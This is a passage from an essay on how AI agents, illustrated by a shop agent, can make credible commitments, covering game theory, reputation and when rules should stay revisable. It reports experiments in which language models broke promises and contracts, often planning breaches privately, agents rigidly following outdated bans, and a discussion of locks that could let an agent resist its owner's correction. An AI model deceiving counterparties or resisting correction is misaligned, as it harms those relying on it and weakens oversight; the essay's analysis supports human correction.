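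Leskelä wrote *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group interested in conflict and cooperation between advanced AI systems. Leskelä defines an agent's commitment ability as the extent to which it can get others to predict its behaviour as accurately as it can itself. A shop agent that would never give in, but can't convince anyone of this, has very little commitment ability.

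### A game of chicken over the cube

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash. Haggling can work the same way. Suppose the shop has already paid for the cube, the customer values it at $50, and nobody else wants it. The shop can insist on $40 and the customer can insist on $30. If both give in, they settle at $35, and if both insist, there is no sale. Each cell shows what the shop takes in, then what the customer gains.

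| | Customer insists on $30 | Customer gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Shop insists on $40 | 0, 0 | 40, 10 |
| Shop gives in | 30, 20 | 35, 15 |

Suppose first that the checkout cannot accept less than $40 and that the customer can see this. The shop is now like a driver who has thrown his steering wheel out of the window. The customer can gain 10 by paying $40 or nothing by insisting, so he pays. (If he had sent an agent of his own with a fixed limit of $30, both sides would have ended up with nothing.)

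Now suppose that the agent only shows him the line "never sell below cost" in a file that it can edit.

1. If he insists on $30, the agent can keep its rule and take nothing, or delete the rule and take $30. An agent that wants the money deletes it.
2. The customer can foresee this, so he expects to gain 20 by insisting and 10 by giving in.
3. He insists, and the cube sells for $30.

Showing him the note achieved nothing, although the line really was in the file when he read it.

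A run might keep the rule even though it could delete it, for any of the reasons resolutions sometimes work. If the customer puts the probability of this at p, insisting gains him 20(1 − p) on average, so he should give in when p is above one-half. But he can't work out p from the note alone, because an agent ready to delete the rule could show him the same line. He needs evidence about the harness or about this agent's past behavior.

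### Noisy and costly observation

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears when the other side observes the commitment with even slight noise.

The problem arises when an agent would rather stay free whatever the other side does. The haggling game illustrates this poorly, because the shop wants to insist anyway if it expects the customer to give in. Suppose instead that the shop promises refunds and can either lock its refund policy or leave it editable. Customers want to place large orders only if the policy is locked. The shop's payoff is again listed first.

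| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| Policy locked | 5, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Policy editable | 6, 0 | 4, 1 |

If customers can always tell whether the policy is locked, the agent locks it and earns 5 instead of 4. But suppose a customer's check gives the wrong answer one time in a hundred. A customer who is sure that the agent has locked the policy will treat a reading of "editable" as an error and place the large order anyway. The agent can then earn 6 by leaving the policy editable, so the customer can't be sure that it is locked. If neither side chooses at random, the only stable outcome is an editable policy and a small order, the same as if the customer had no way to check.

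Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out random choices. When the noise is small, his game always has an equilibrium with some randomness that is close to the outcome under perfect observation. In the refund example, the agent locks the policy about 98% of the time, and a customer whose check reads "editable" still places a large order 49% of the time. The agent earns 4.99 on average, almost as much as with a perfect check. People also don't seem to play as Bagwell predicted. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment that varied the quality of the signal in four versions of a similar game and found no support for his result among experienced players.

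An occasional misreading therefore needn't worry the shop much, but a check that takes effort might. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Vardy (2013) showed that in many standard games, if observing a commitment takes the other side even a little effort, both sides end up with the same payoffs as if it were invisible. A customer who is confident that the policy is locked has no reason to make the effort to check, and if nobody checks, the agent has no reason to lock it. The shop should make checking effortless, for example by having the checkout display its minimum price.

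### Programs that read each other

Two software agents could go further and read the programs that make each other's decisions. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this possibility in 2004. Suppose that two shops can lend each other stock. If both lend, each gains 3, and if both refuse, each gains 1. If only one lends, it gets nothing and the other gets 4. Each shop does better by refusing whatever the other does, so normally both refuse. Now let each shop hand in a program that can read the other's before it acts, and suppose both hand in this one:

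*If the other program is identical to this one, lend. Otherwise, refuse.*

Both programs lend, and each shop gets 3. If one shop submitted a different program, the other shop's program would not lend, and the shop that switched would get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

In 2010, Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a "folk theorem" about commitments of this kind, which depend on what the other side has committed to. Two players can use them to sustain any achievable outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone. In the lending game, each shop can secure 1 by refusing, so the two could sustain mutual lending. They could also sustain an unfair deal in which one shop always lends and the other lends half the time. The first shop would get 1.5 and the second 3.5.

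Both results assume that the program each side reads is the one that will act. If a shop can show the conditional program and then replace it with "always refuse", it gets 4 and the shop that trusted it gets nothing. A shop that expects this will refuse, and both are back at 1. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists code that is changed after inspection among the difficulties for program equilibrium, along with code that nobody can fully inspect.

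The shop agent has both problems. Its runs can edit its notes after a customer has read them. The notes are also only a small part of what determines its behaviour, which depends on the model's weights, the harness and the rest of the context as well. Even if a customer knew that the pricing rule would stay in the file, he couldn't work out from it what the model would do if he argued.

Special hardware could stop a shop from swapping programs. Schlegel and Sun describe trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that even the computer's operator should not be able to read or alter. These can also send outsiders cryptographic proof of which program is running. The shop could run its checkout in one and prove to customers that the code refuses any price below cost. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on this protection, for instance by measuring how the processor uses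 its memory. It also helps much less if the program is a language model, because customers would learn which model they were dealing with but not whether it would keep its commitments.

### Other ways to be believed

Leskelä considers several ways AI systems might make credible commitments to each other and finds serious drawbacks in all of them. If developers keep using current methods, the systems may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. They might even be worse than people at judging each other's honesty, since people share an evolutionary history and are adapted to living together.

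A much more capable system could arbitrate by judging whether a commitment was sincere, without having to punish anyone. But running it might cost more than the extra deals were worth. Agents could instead vouch for each other. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have dealt with each other before, B can help A and C reach an agreement. This works only if the necessary trust between A and B and between B and C already exists.

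Simple automatic devices, such as a checkout that refuses low prices, are easier to verify. But they are too crude for most contracts, they can go wrong when something unexpected happens, and a clever agent may find a way around them. For example, the shop agent could charge $40 for the cube and give the customer a $10 voucher. The owner could also delegate sales to an agent that cares only about profit margins, but customers would have to believe that the owner wouldn't change the agent's goals later.

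Leskelä thinks AI systems will usually find it easier to commit to cooperation than to threats, because proving a commitment often takes the other side's help. A customer might go to some trouble to verify a refund policy, but a blackmail victim has little reason to help the blackmailer prove he is serious. Automatic devices are an exception, because they suit destructive threats well. Leskelä's argument is largely speculative and concerns future systems far more capable than a shop agent.

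Schlegel and Sun add the possibility that an agent could prove it had forgotten something. Suppose the shop offers the same customer lunch on two days. Lunch is worth the same to him each day, and from the shop's point of view that could equally well be any amount from $0 to $10. If the shop remembers what he did, it charges $3 on the first day. On the second, it charges $6 if he bought lunch and $3 if he didn't. He can see this coming, so he buys on the first day only if lunch is worth at least $6 to him. The shop's average takings are

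0.4 × ($3 + $6) + 0.3 × $3 = $4.50

If the shop provably forgets him overnight, it charges $5 each day. He has no reason to refuse a price he would otherwise accept, so he buys on both days if lunch is worth at least $5 to him, and the shop takes $5.00 on average. It earns more because it can't use what it learned about him.

An agent's erasable memory could therefore help it keep a promise not to use information against the customer who supplied it. But the customer has to know that no copy survives, and an ordinary delete command doesn't prove that. Schlegel and Sun propose running the agent in a trusted execution environment that guarantees the deletion, so this commitment also depends on an external constraint.

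### How models treat promises that nothing enforces

If a model can delete its commitment, the other party has to rely on the model's tendency to keep its word. Several experiments from 2026 measured this tendency in games. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in one-off games. Each prompt described the game, told the model what it had publicly announced and what the other players had announced, and asked what it would actually do. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain by breaking a promise when this left the group no worse off, and 38.4% when it harmed the group.

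In one of the games, some models may have ignored their promises altogether. Each player has five tokens and earns most by keeping them all, though the group does best if everyone puts them into a shared pool. If announcements from 0 to 5 came up equally often, a model that always kept its tokens, whatever it had announced, would break its promise in five cases out of six, or 83%. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B all broke their promises 83% of the time. If they were keeping all their tokens every time, their promises weren't binding, because they would have done the same without them.

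The experimenters had assigned these promises, so the models were not breaking commitments they had chosen themselves. Another model read the explanations for 20,428 broken promises and found that most models usually showed little or no awareness of having broken one. This is only weak evidence that they acted without thinking, since the prompt asked for brief reasoning.

A companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had agents make their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then privately chose one. When all five agents ran on the same model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke one in a game where the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, but broke 61.9% in a game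 where somebody has to make a sacrifice for everyone. Across the games, Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%, and GPT-5.2's from 15.3% to 96.7%.

Where agents broke their announcements most often, they had already planned over 90% of the breaches in private. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ. But in the game where somebody has to take a loss, GPT-5.2 planned only 4.5% of its breaches and apparently decided on the rest after hearing from the other agents.

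Breaking an announcement sometimes hurt no one. In a game about diners who split the bill, groups of Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left them all better off than if they had ordered what they announced. But Llama also tended to believe other models. When a single Llama agent sat with four Claude agents, it ordered the cheap dish when they said they would, but they ordered the expensive one. As a result, it earned 0.02 per round while they earned 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues warn against treating their rates as estimates of how deployed systems behave.

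The closest match to a shop is an experiment in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026). Agents acted as customers or suppliers under 11-week catering contracts, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. To study how agents keep contracts separately from how they negotiate them, Sajja and colleagues gave the agents 180 ready-made contracts and a program as the other party. One version of the program complied for as long as the agent did.

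Even against this cooperative partner, the agents often broke the contract first. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke it first in 41.7% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 28.9% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16.1%. As a customer, Sol did so in 90%, typically by withholding the final payment after receiving all the goods. These agents had been told to maximise their own payoff. When Sajja and colleagues told them either not to break the contract first or that they would deal with the same party again, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, though the agents also earned less. The instruction to maximise may therefore explain many of the breaches. But a shop owner could easily give an agent a similar instruction, and the shop's customers wouldn't see the prompt.

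An older experiment shows how enforcement can help. *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) let GPT-4 agents propose contracts that required anyone who let the others down to pay them. Code collected the payment, so the agents didn't have to trust each other's promises to pay. In a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the lending game, total rewards rose from 20 to 60, though there were only ten runs.

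### Breach and failure to perform

If a customer arrives on Friday and the cube the shop promised to keep for him is gone, the agent may have sold it to someone who offered more. That would be a planned breach, a form of revocation. But the agent may have remembered the promise all week and lost the cube to a burst pipe. That is a failure to perform, not a revocation or a lapse, because the agent was still trying to do what it had promised.

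In the experiment by Sajja and colleagues, suppliers could fail through bad luck, since ingredients spoiled, went missing in transit and changed in price. Even a program designed to comply broke the contract first in 2.8% of games. The models' rates were far higher and didn't fall when the contracts became easier to fulfil. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6% of the suppliers'. Customers only had to pay on time, whereas suppliers could also miscalculate how much to buy. One Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then stopped because it had decided it would lose less money by forgoing those payments than by continuing to deliver.

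Other parties can protect themselves by agreeing in advance what happens if a delivery falls short. The contracts in this experiment could provide for a smaller payment, a substitute product or a later delivery. Such clauses don't prevent planned breaches, and adding them made little difference to how often the models broke their contracts. To discourage a planned breach, the other party needs a lock or some way to make the agent worse off if it breaks the contract.

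### When a reputation can replace a lock

One thing an agent can lose is future business. Suppose another buyer offers the shop $10 more for the reserved cube. The agent gains by keeping its promise if

G < m × δv / (1 − δ)

Here G is the $10, v is what the first customer's trust is worth each week, and δ is the probability each week that he will still be a customer the next. The last term, m, is the probability that he learns of the breach and connects it with the agent he would deal with next time. If his trust is worth $2 a week, δ is 0.9, and m is 1, then the right side is $18, so the agent should keep the cube for him. If δ falls to 0.8, the right side is $8 and the agent should sell. It should also sell if δ stays at 0.9 but m is 0.5, which makes the right side $9.

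A reputation can therefore replace a lock only if the parties expect to keep dealing with each other, the agent has a stable identity, and there is a record of its conduct that it can't alter. Even then, it can fail at the end of a relationship. GPT-5.6 Sol's withheld final payments fit this pattern, because by then the supplier had nothing left to refuse. Leskelä adds that when stakes rise over time, early good conduct proves little, since even an agent that intended to cheat eventually would behave well while the stakes were low.

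Other parties also have to reward good conduct. In the restaurant game, groups of GPT-5.2 agents remembered who had broken their word, but still broke at least 90% of their announcements in every round. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played together, they soon began to announce truthfully that they would order the expensive dish. They treated each other no better than before, but their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, so a reputation for honesty may mean only that an agent is predictable.

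Copying an agent can remove the deterrent to cheating that repeated dealings provide. If the owner runs a hundred copies and each serves a customer only once, no copy will have to deal again with a customer it has cheated. The deterrent remains if each copy cares about the others' sales and customers hold every copy responsible for what one does, which is reasonable when all the copies run on the same model.

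Resetting the agent's memory can leave it with no record that it has a regular customer to lose. It also helps customers who repeat an offer until the agent accepts, because each new run has no record of the earlier refusals. If each run independently has a 10% chance of accepting, the customer has a 65% chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

An agent's identity is also easy to change or copy. The owner can escape a bad record by relaunching the agent under a new name, and a stranger can load a trusted agent's notes into his own agent and claim its history. A reset keeps the name but may remove the notes that made the agent reliable. The owner can also run a different model under the same name. Customers would do better to attach the record to the owner's business, which is harder to replace than an agent. The owner then stands to lose when the agent breaks a commitment, and so has a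 good reason to lock its commitments.

The record of an agent's dealings can survive a reset if someone else holds it, as with customer reviews or a tamper-evident log. If the agent runs as many copies, the record has to combine the dealings of all of them. Otherwise each copy could break one promise and still have a nearly clean record.

The people relying on the record also need to remember it or look it up. Schlegel and Sun imagine a gang that kills anyone who offers it too little money, so that its next victims will pay more. If everyone it threatens provably forgets what it has done, killing no longer earns the gang anything, and it accepts small payments. Forgetting would weaken a good reputation in the same way. If customers sent agents to the shop and reset them after every purchase, the shop would lose little by breaking its word to them, unless the agents checked its record before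 buying.

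## When a commitment should remain open to change

Customers may trust a locked pricing rule more than one the agent can delete, but a lock also keeps the rule in force when following it is a mistake. Suppose the shop has a tray of pastries that cost $60 and will be stale by morning, and a café offers $40 for all of them. If the rule forbids selling below cost and the agent can't change it, the agent has to turn down the $40 and throw the pastries away.

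The run that wrote the rule may not have thought of pastries. It may also have been wrong about the sales that prompted the rule. The week's accounts showed how much the shop lost on each below-cost sale, but not how much it would have lost by keeping the goods. If most of those goods were close to their expiry date, the run banned all below-cost sales because of a few that were sensible.

Precommitment can remove options that the person would have been right to take. Seneca writes that Julius Caesar, after winning the civil war, found letters that hostile or neutral men had sent to his rival Pompey, and burned them so that he would not become angry with the writers. He also lost the chance to learn about those men from the letters. Several of his assassins had fought for Pompey, though nobody knows whether the letters would have warned him.

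### Elster's second thoughts

Elster at first compared constitutions to self-binding, but he retreated from the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He pointed out that even Ulysses constrained others, since he put wax in the rowers' ears as well as having himself tied to the mast.

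Elster argues that a person, however divided, has a part that can plan for the whole, whereas no group in a society has a built-in claim to represent the general interest. A generation that entrenches a rule may only be a faction protecting its victory. The shop agent falls between these two cases. Its runs share a model and an owner, but writing the rule first doesn't put one run in charge of the others. The accounts run has a better claim than the haggling run only because it has better information and no customer to please. If the accounts are misleading, it loses much of that advantage.

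The usual case for precommitment is that someone who is calm now can prevent decisions made in passion later, an argument Elster (2003) examines in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*. But the person making the commitment can be the one in a passion. Elster has noted elsewhere that people tend to write constitutions in a crisis, when feelings run high. Calm people can also be wrong. *Part I Design Processes*, on designing collective decisions, warns against assuming that biases come mainly from passion and neglecting "cold" errors of reasoning. It adds that passion is not always harmful.

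Both mistakes could happen in the shop. The accounts run could calmly draw too broad a rule from one bad week. A haggling run could write "always match a price the customer has seen elsewhere" because a customer talked it into it. If the harness locks each new rule when a run saves it, the weekly review won't be able to change the customer's rule. A developer who stops runs from deleting rules while a customer is present should therefore also stop them from locking new ones.

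Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an article that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story, they know because of Circe's warning. The shop's owner has no such warning, but can compare what happened to the goods the agent refused to discount with what happened to the goods it sold. If most of the refused goods were thrown away, the run that wrote the rule was probably the one to distrust.

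### Charging for exceptions

The economists Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos analysed the conflict between commitment and flexibility in 2006. In their model, a person divides her money between spending now and saving. She has reason to keep some flexibility, because she expects to learn later how urgently she needs the money, but also to limit it, because she expects to be tempted to spend too much. Nobody else can see how urgent her need is, so if her plan released more money whenever she reported an emergency, she would report one whenever she was tempted.

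They found that the best plan always includes a minimum amount of saving. Above that minimum she can spend as she likes, so she can respond to moderate needs without proving them. The minimum prevents the worst overspending, but it also limits what she can spend in a real emergency. A similar rule for the shop might be "never sell for less than 80% of cost". The agent could then sell the cube for $32 but not $30. It would also have to turn down the café, because 80% of the cost of the pastries is $48.

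The shop could instead charge the agent for breaking its rule, since a run revokes a commitment only when it gains more than it loses. Breaking the rule is worth 30 to the run tempted to sell the cube and 40 to the run with the pastries, so a charge of 35 stops the cube sale and allows the pastry sale. Under this method, which economists call screening, nobody has to judge either run's story, because only the run with more to gain is willing to pay.

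Suppose the customer who wants the cube also promises to send his whole team to the shop, and the sale seems worth 50 to the run he is talking to.

| Cost of breaking the rule | Tempted run, gain of 50 | Run with pastries, gain of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | sells | sells |
| 45 | sells | refuses |
| 55 | refuses | refuses |

No single penalty for making an exception stops the cube sale and still allows the pastry sale. A penalty of 45 is the worst choice because it allows only the cube sale, which the shop should refuse. Penalties work when the agent values good exceptions more than temptations during a run, but a persuasive customer can make a bad sale look better than any good one.

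The owner then has to decide whether to block both kinds of sale or allow both, which depends on how common each is. Say that a tempted sale really costs the shop $20, because other customers hear about it and start to haggle, and that a sale of spoiling stock gains it $40. If q is the share of tempted runs among those that want to break the rule, blocking both is better when

20q > 40(1 − q)

that is, when more than two-thirds of them are tempted.

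When price alone can't distinguish the cases, a rule can use other evidence. If the harness allowed below-cost sales only of goods that the inventory lists as expiring within a day, the agent could sell the pastries this way but not the cube, however much the customer promised. This works only if the agent can't edit the expiry dates.

### Rules that have gone out of date

An agent can't ask for an outdated rule to be changed unless it suspects that the rule is outdated. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether models check for outdated rules. Each agent inherited six one-line notes about a business, each linked to the archived record behind it, and could make two lookups before choosing among five actions. One note said that a targeted discount had brought some benefit but also done measurable harm, and that the business must not repeat it. In some versions,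 a newer record had since withdrawn that ban, and looking up the note would have shown the agent both the original record and the newer one. Then a competitor cut its prices again, which made the discount tempting.

Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI looked up the note in only 20.1% of episodes in the main run and 23.1% in a repeat. When the ban was out of date, about three-quarters of decisions still followed it. In the main run, all 32 agents that had looked up the outdated note chose the discount, which the newer record allowed, but only two of the 118 that hadn't looked it up did. Ten other models followed the outdated ban less often, but still in 63% of episodes.

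Unlike the agents in *Unfinished-Bench*, which read rules and broke them, these agents seem to have been restrained too well by an inherited line. When Nakayashiki replaced the ban and the bad result in the note with neutral text, about a fifth of the agents chose the discount, even though most had looked up the record and could see the ban there. The edit also removed the evidence that the discount had done harm, so this doesn't show that the ban itself restrained them. The agents also hadn't written the note and had no opportunity to delete it.

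When the experimenter used one of the two look-ups on the right note, the number of decisions that followed the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The increase shows how much harm poor checking did, but a developer can't make the same correction without already knowing which note is out of date. Allowing more look-ups also helped. Agents chose the right note 5.3% of the time with one look-up and 88.7% with four. Random choice would have given 16.7% and 66.7%, so the agents neglected the ban only when look-ups were scarce.

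Showing the date of the latest record beside each note made no measurable difference. Agents did much better with a one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that state a limit or prohibition on an action they are considering. In a set of notes with three such limits, one of them outdated, the instruction raised the number of decisions that followed the current record from 16 of 150 to all 150. However, the outdated limit was on the tempting action, so an agent looking for relevant limits was likely to find it. An agent with fifty relevant rules and two look-ups would be much less likely to find it.

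*Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) allowed the agent only one look-up and varied the guidance in the notes on where to use it. The right note to look up was now one that described the discount favorably and omitted the ban. Without guidance, the same six models looked it up in 1.7% of episodes. They did so in 56.2% when a line in the notes gave its identification number, and in 91.2% when the line instead described it as "a record that could invalidate a direction you are not currently planning to take". On nine other models, the description had only a small advantage over the number, 83.3% against 76.1%, which could have been chance.

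Small changes in wording sometimes had very large effects. Claude Opus 5 followed the description in 40 of 40 episodes, but in none of 40 when the line also gave the note's number. Adding "set by the operator; follow it" restored the effect. Better checking didn't always improve the decision. When the ban was out of date, the description led Opus 5 to follow the current record far more often, but Claude Fable 5.1 followed it less often than with no guidance.

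The shop's developer could put a similar instruction beside the pricing rule: "before refusing a sale because of this rule, check whether the owner has changed it". Given these results, the developer should test that exact sentence on the model that will read it. Someone also has to record any change to the rule, or the agent won't find it when it checks.

### Ways to leave room for change

A rule can include provisions for its own revision. Each provision below would let some bad sales through or block some good ones.

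| Provision | Bad sale it may allow | Good sale it may block |
|---|---|---|
| The rule expires after 30 days | The cube for $30 on day 31 | The pastries on day 29 |
| Exception for stock about to spoil | Goods with a wrong date in the inventory | Clearing a discontinued product |
| Recorded reason for the rule | A sale that a run wrongly thinks the reason doesn't cover | A sale that only an unrecorded fact would justify |
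| Weekly review | Any sale under a bad change made at the review | The pastries, if they spoil before the review |
| One-day delay on changes | The cube, if the run is still persuaded tomorrow | The pastries, which spoil tonight |

Expiry dates limit how long a mistake can last. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, by his reckoning the time it takes a new generation to replace the one that made it. But a rule with an expiry date lapses whether or not it is still useful, and a customer who knows the date can wait for it. The harness could reduce this problem by keeping an expired rule in force until a run has reviewed it, though the rule would become permanent if the review never happened.

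Stated exceptions suit cases that the writer can foresee and the harness can check. An exception for stock that is about to spoil meets both conditions if the inventory has reliable dates, but an exception for any "good reason" meets neither.

A recorded reason helps with cases nobody foresaw. If the note reads "never sell below cost, because discounts to staff lost us $200 in March", the agent can see on a later run that the café's offer has nothing to do with staff discounts, and what to check when circumstances change. But a reason may make the rule look more settled than it is. Nakayashiki's agents looked up the note about 20% of the time when it contained the ban and the evidence for it, and 67% of the time when it contained neither. The experiment doesn't show whether the ban or the evidence made the difference.

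A periodic review relies on the accounts, which list sales but not offers the agent refused. A review based only on the accounts will include every loss from a discount but not the café's $40, so it will tend to favor keeping a strict rule even when the rule does more harm than good. The agent should therefore log each refusal, the amount offered and what later happened to the goods.

Elster writes in *Explaining social behavior* that governments make people wait before some important decisions so that passions can cool, but that people rarely impose such delays on themselves, perhaps because they lack the means. A harness gives an agent an easy way to do this. The agent's context may still hold the customer's arguments the next day, so the main benefit of waiting may be that the owner has time to notice the proposed change.

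The shop could combine several of these provisions. An exception for expiring stock would deal with the pastries immediately, and a day's delay would apply only to changes in the rule itself. The shop would need to add the exception before the café makes its offer, because there would be no time to wait a day for it afterward.

### Correction by the people responsible

Sometimes the owner sees that a rule is wrong before the agent does. The harness can stop every run of the agent from changing the rule and still let the owner change it, as AWS's governance mode lets a user with special permission delete a locked file.

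The main argument for letting the owner change a locked rule is that the lock is meant to stop a customer from influencing the run he is talking to, and the owner isn't in that conversation. Someone must also be able to correct a mistaken rule. If the agent locked "never give refunds" against everyone, the shop would keep wrongly refusing refunds even after its owner had seen the mistake.

AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down. Self-binding could undermine corrigibility, because a lock those people can't open would help an agent with a badly specified goal resist correction. An agent should therefore be able to ask for a lock against its own later runs only if the people responsible for it can still open that lock.

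*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026), a position paper, uses the story of Odysseus to argue that a correctable system must allow revision without accepting every later request for it. Chang argues that refusing a request protects agency when the person or system making it is predictably under the influence of its surroundings. This describes the haggling run well. But it would be dangerous for the agent to apply this principle to its owner, because it could then reject any correction by judging that the owner was under an influence. A customer might even persuade it that the owner had been deceived. Chang wants revisions to go through legitimate governance, which suggests that someone outside the agent should make this judgement, but the shop would still have to decide who.

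Owners can also make mistakes or be deceived. They can misread the accounts, approve a change late at night or believe a forged message from a supplier. Once customers know that only the owner can change the rule, those who used to try to persuade the agent will try to persuade the owner instead. Locking the rule against the agent but not the owner does not prevent any of this.

Owners can also bind themselves. Spinoza wrote that kings follow Ulysses's example when they tell their judges to apply the law even against the king's own orders. The shop's owner could require a day's delay and a second person's approval before the pricing rule is loosened, but let an order to stop selling take effect at once. An impostor who got into the owner's account could then close the shop for an afternoon but could not immediately sell off the stock. Stopping sales can also do harm, for example to a customer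 who was due to collect the cube that day, but the owner can usually fix that.

The second person might also be mistaken, and adding a third would make a mistake less likely but not impossible. Somebody has to make the final decision, unless the developer makes the rule impossible to change. With the pricing rule, a bad decision by the owner would lose the shop some money, and the owner could reverse it the next day. If nobody could change the rule, a bad one would keep losing the shop money. The choice is harder when the effects of a change can't be undone. If the shop has promised customers that it will never pass on their addresses, the owner can reinstate the rule after a leak but can't get the addresses back. A developer might reasonably make that rule much harder to loosen, even for the owner, while still letting the owner shut the agent down.
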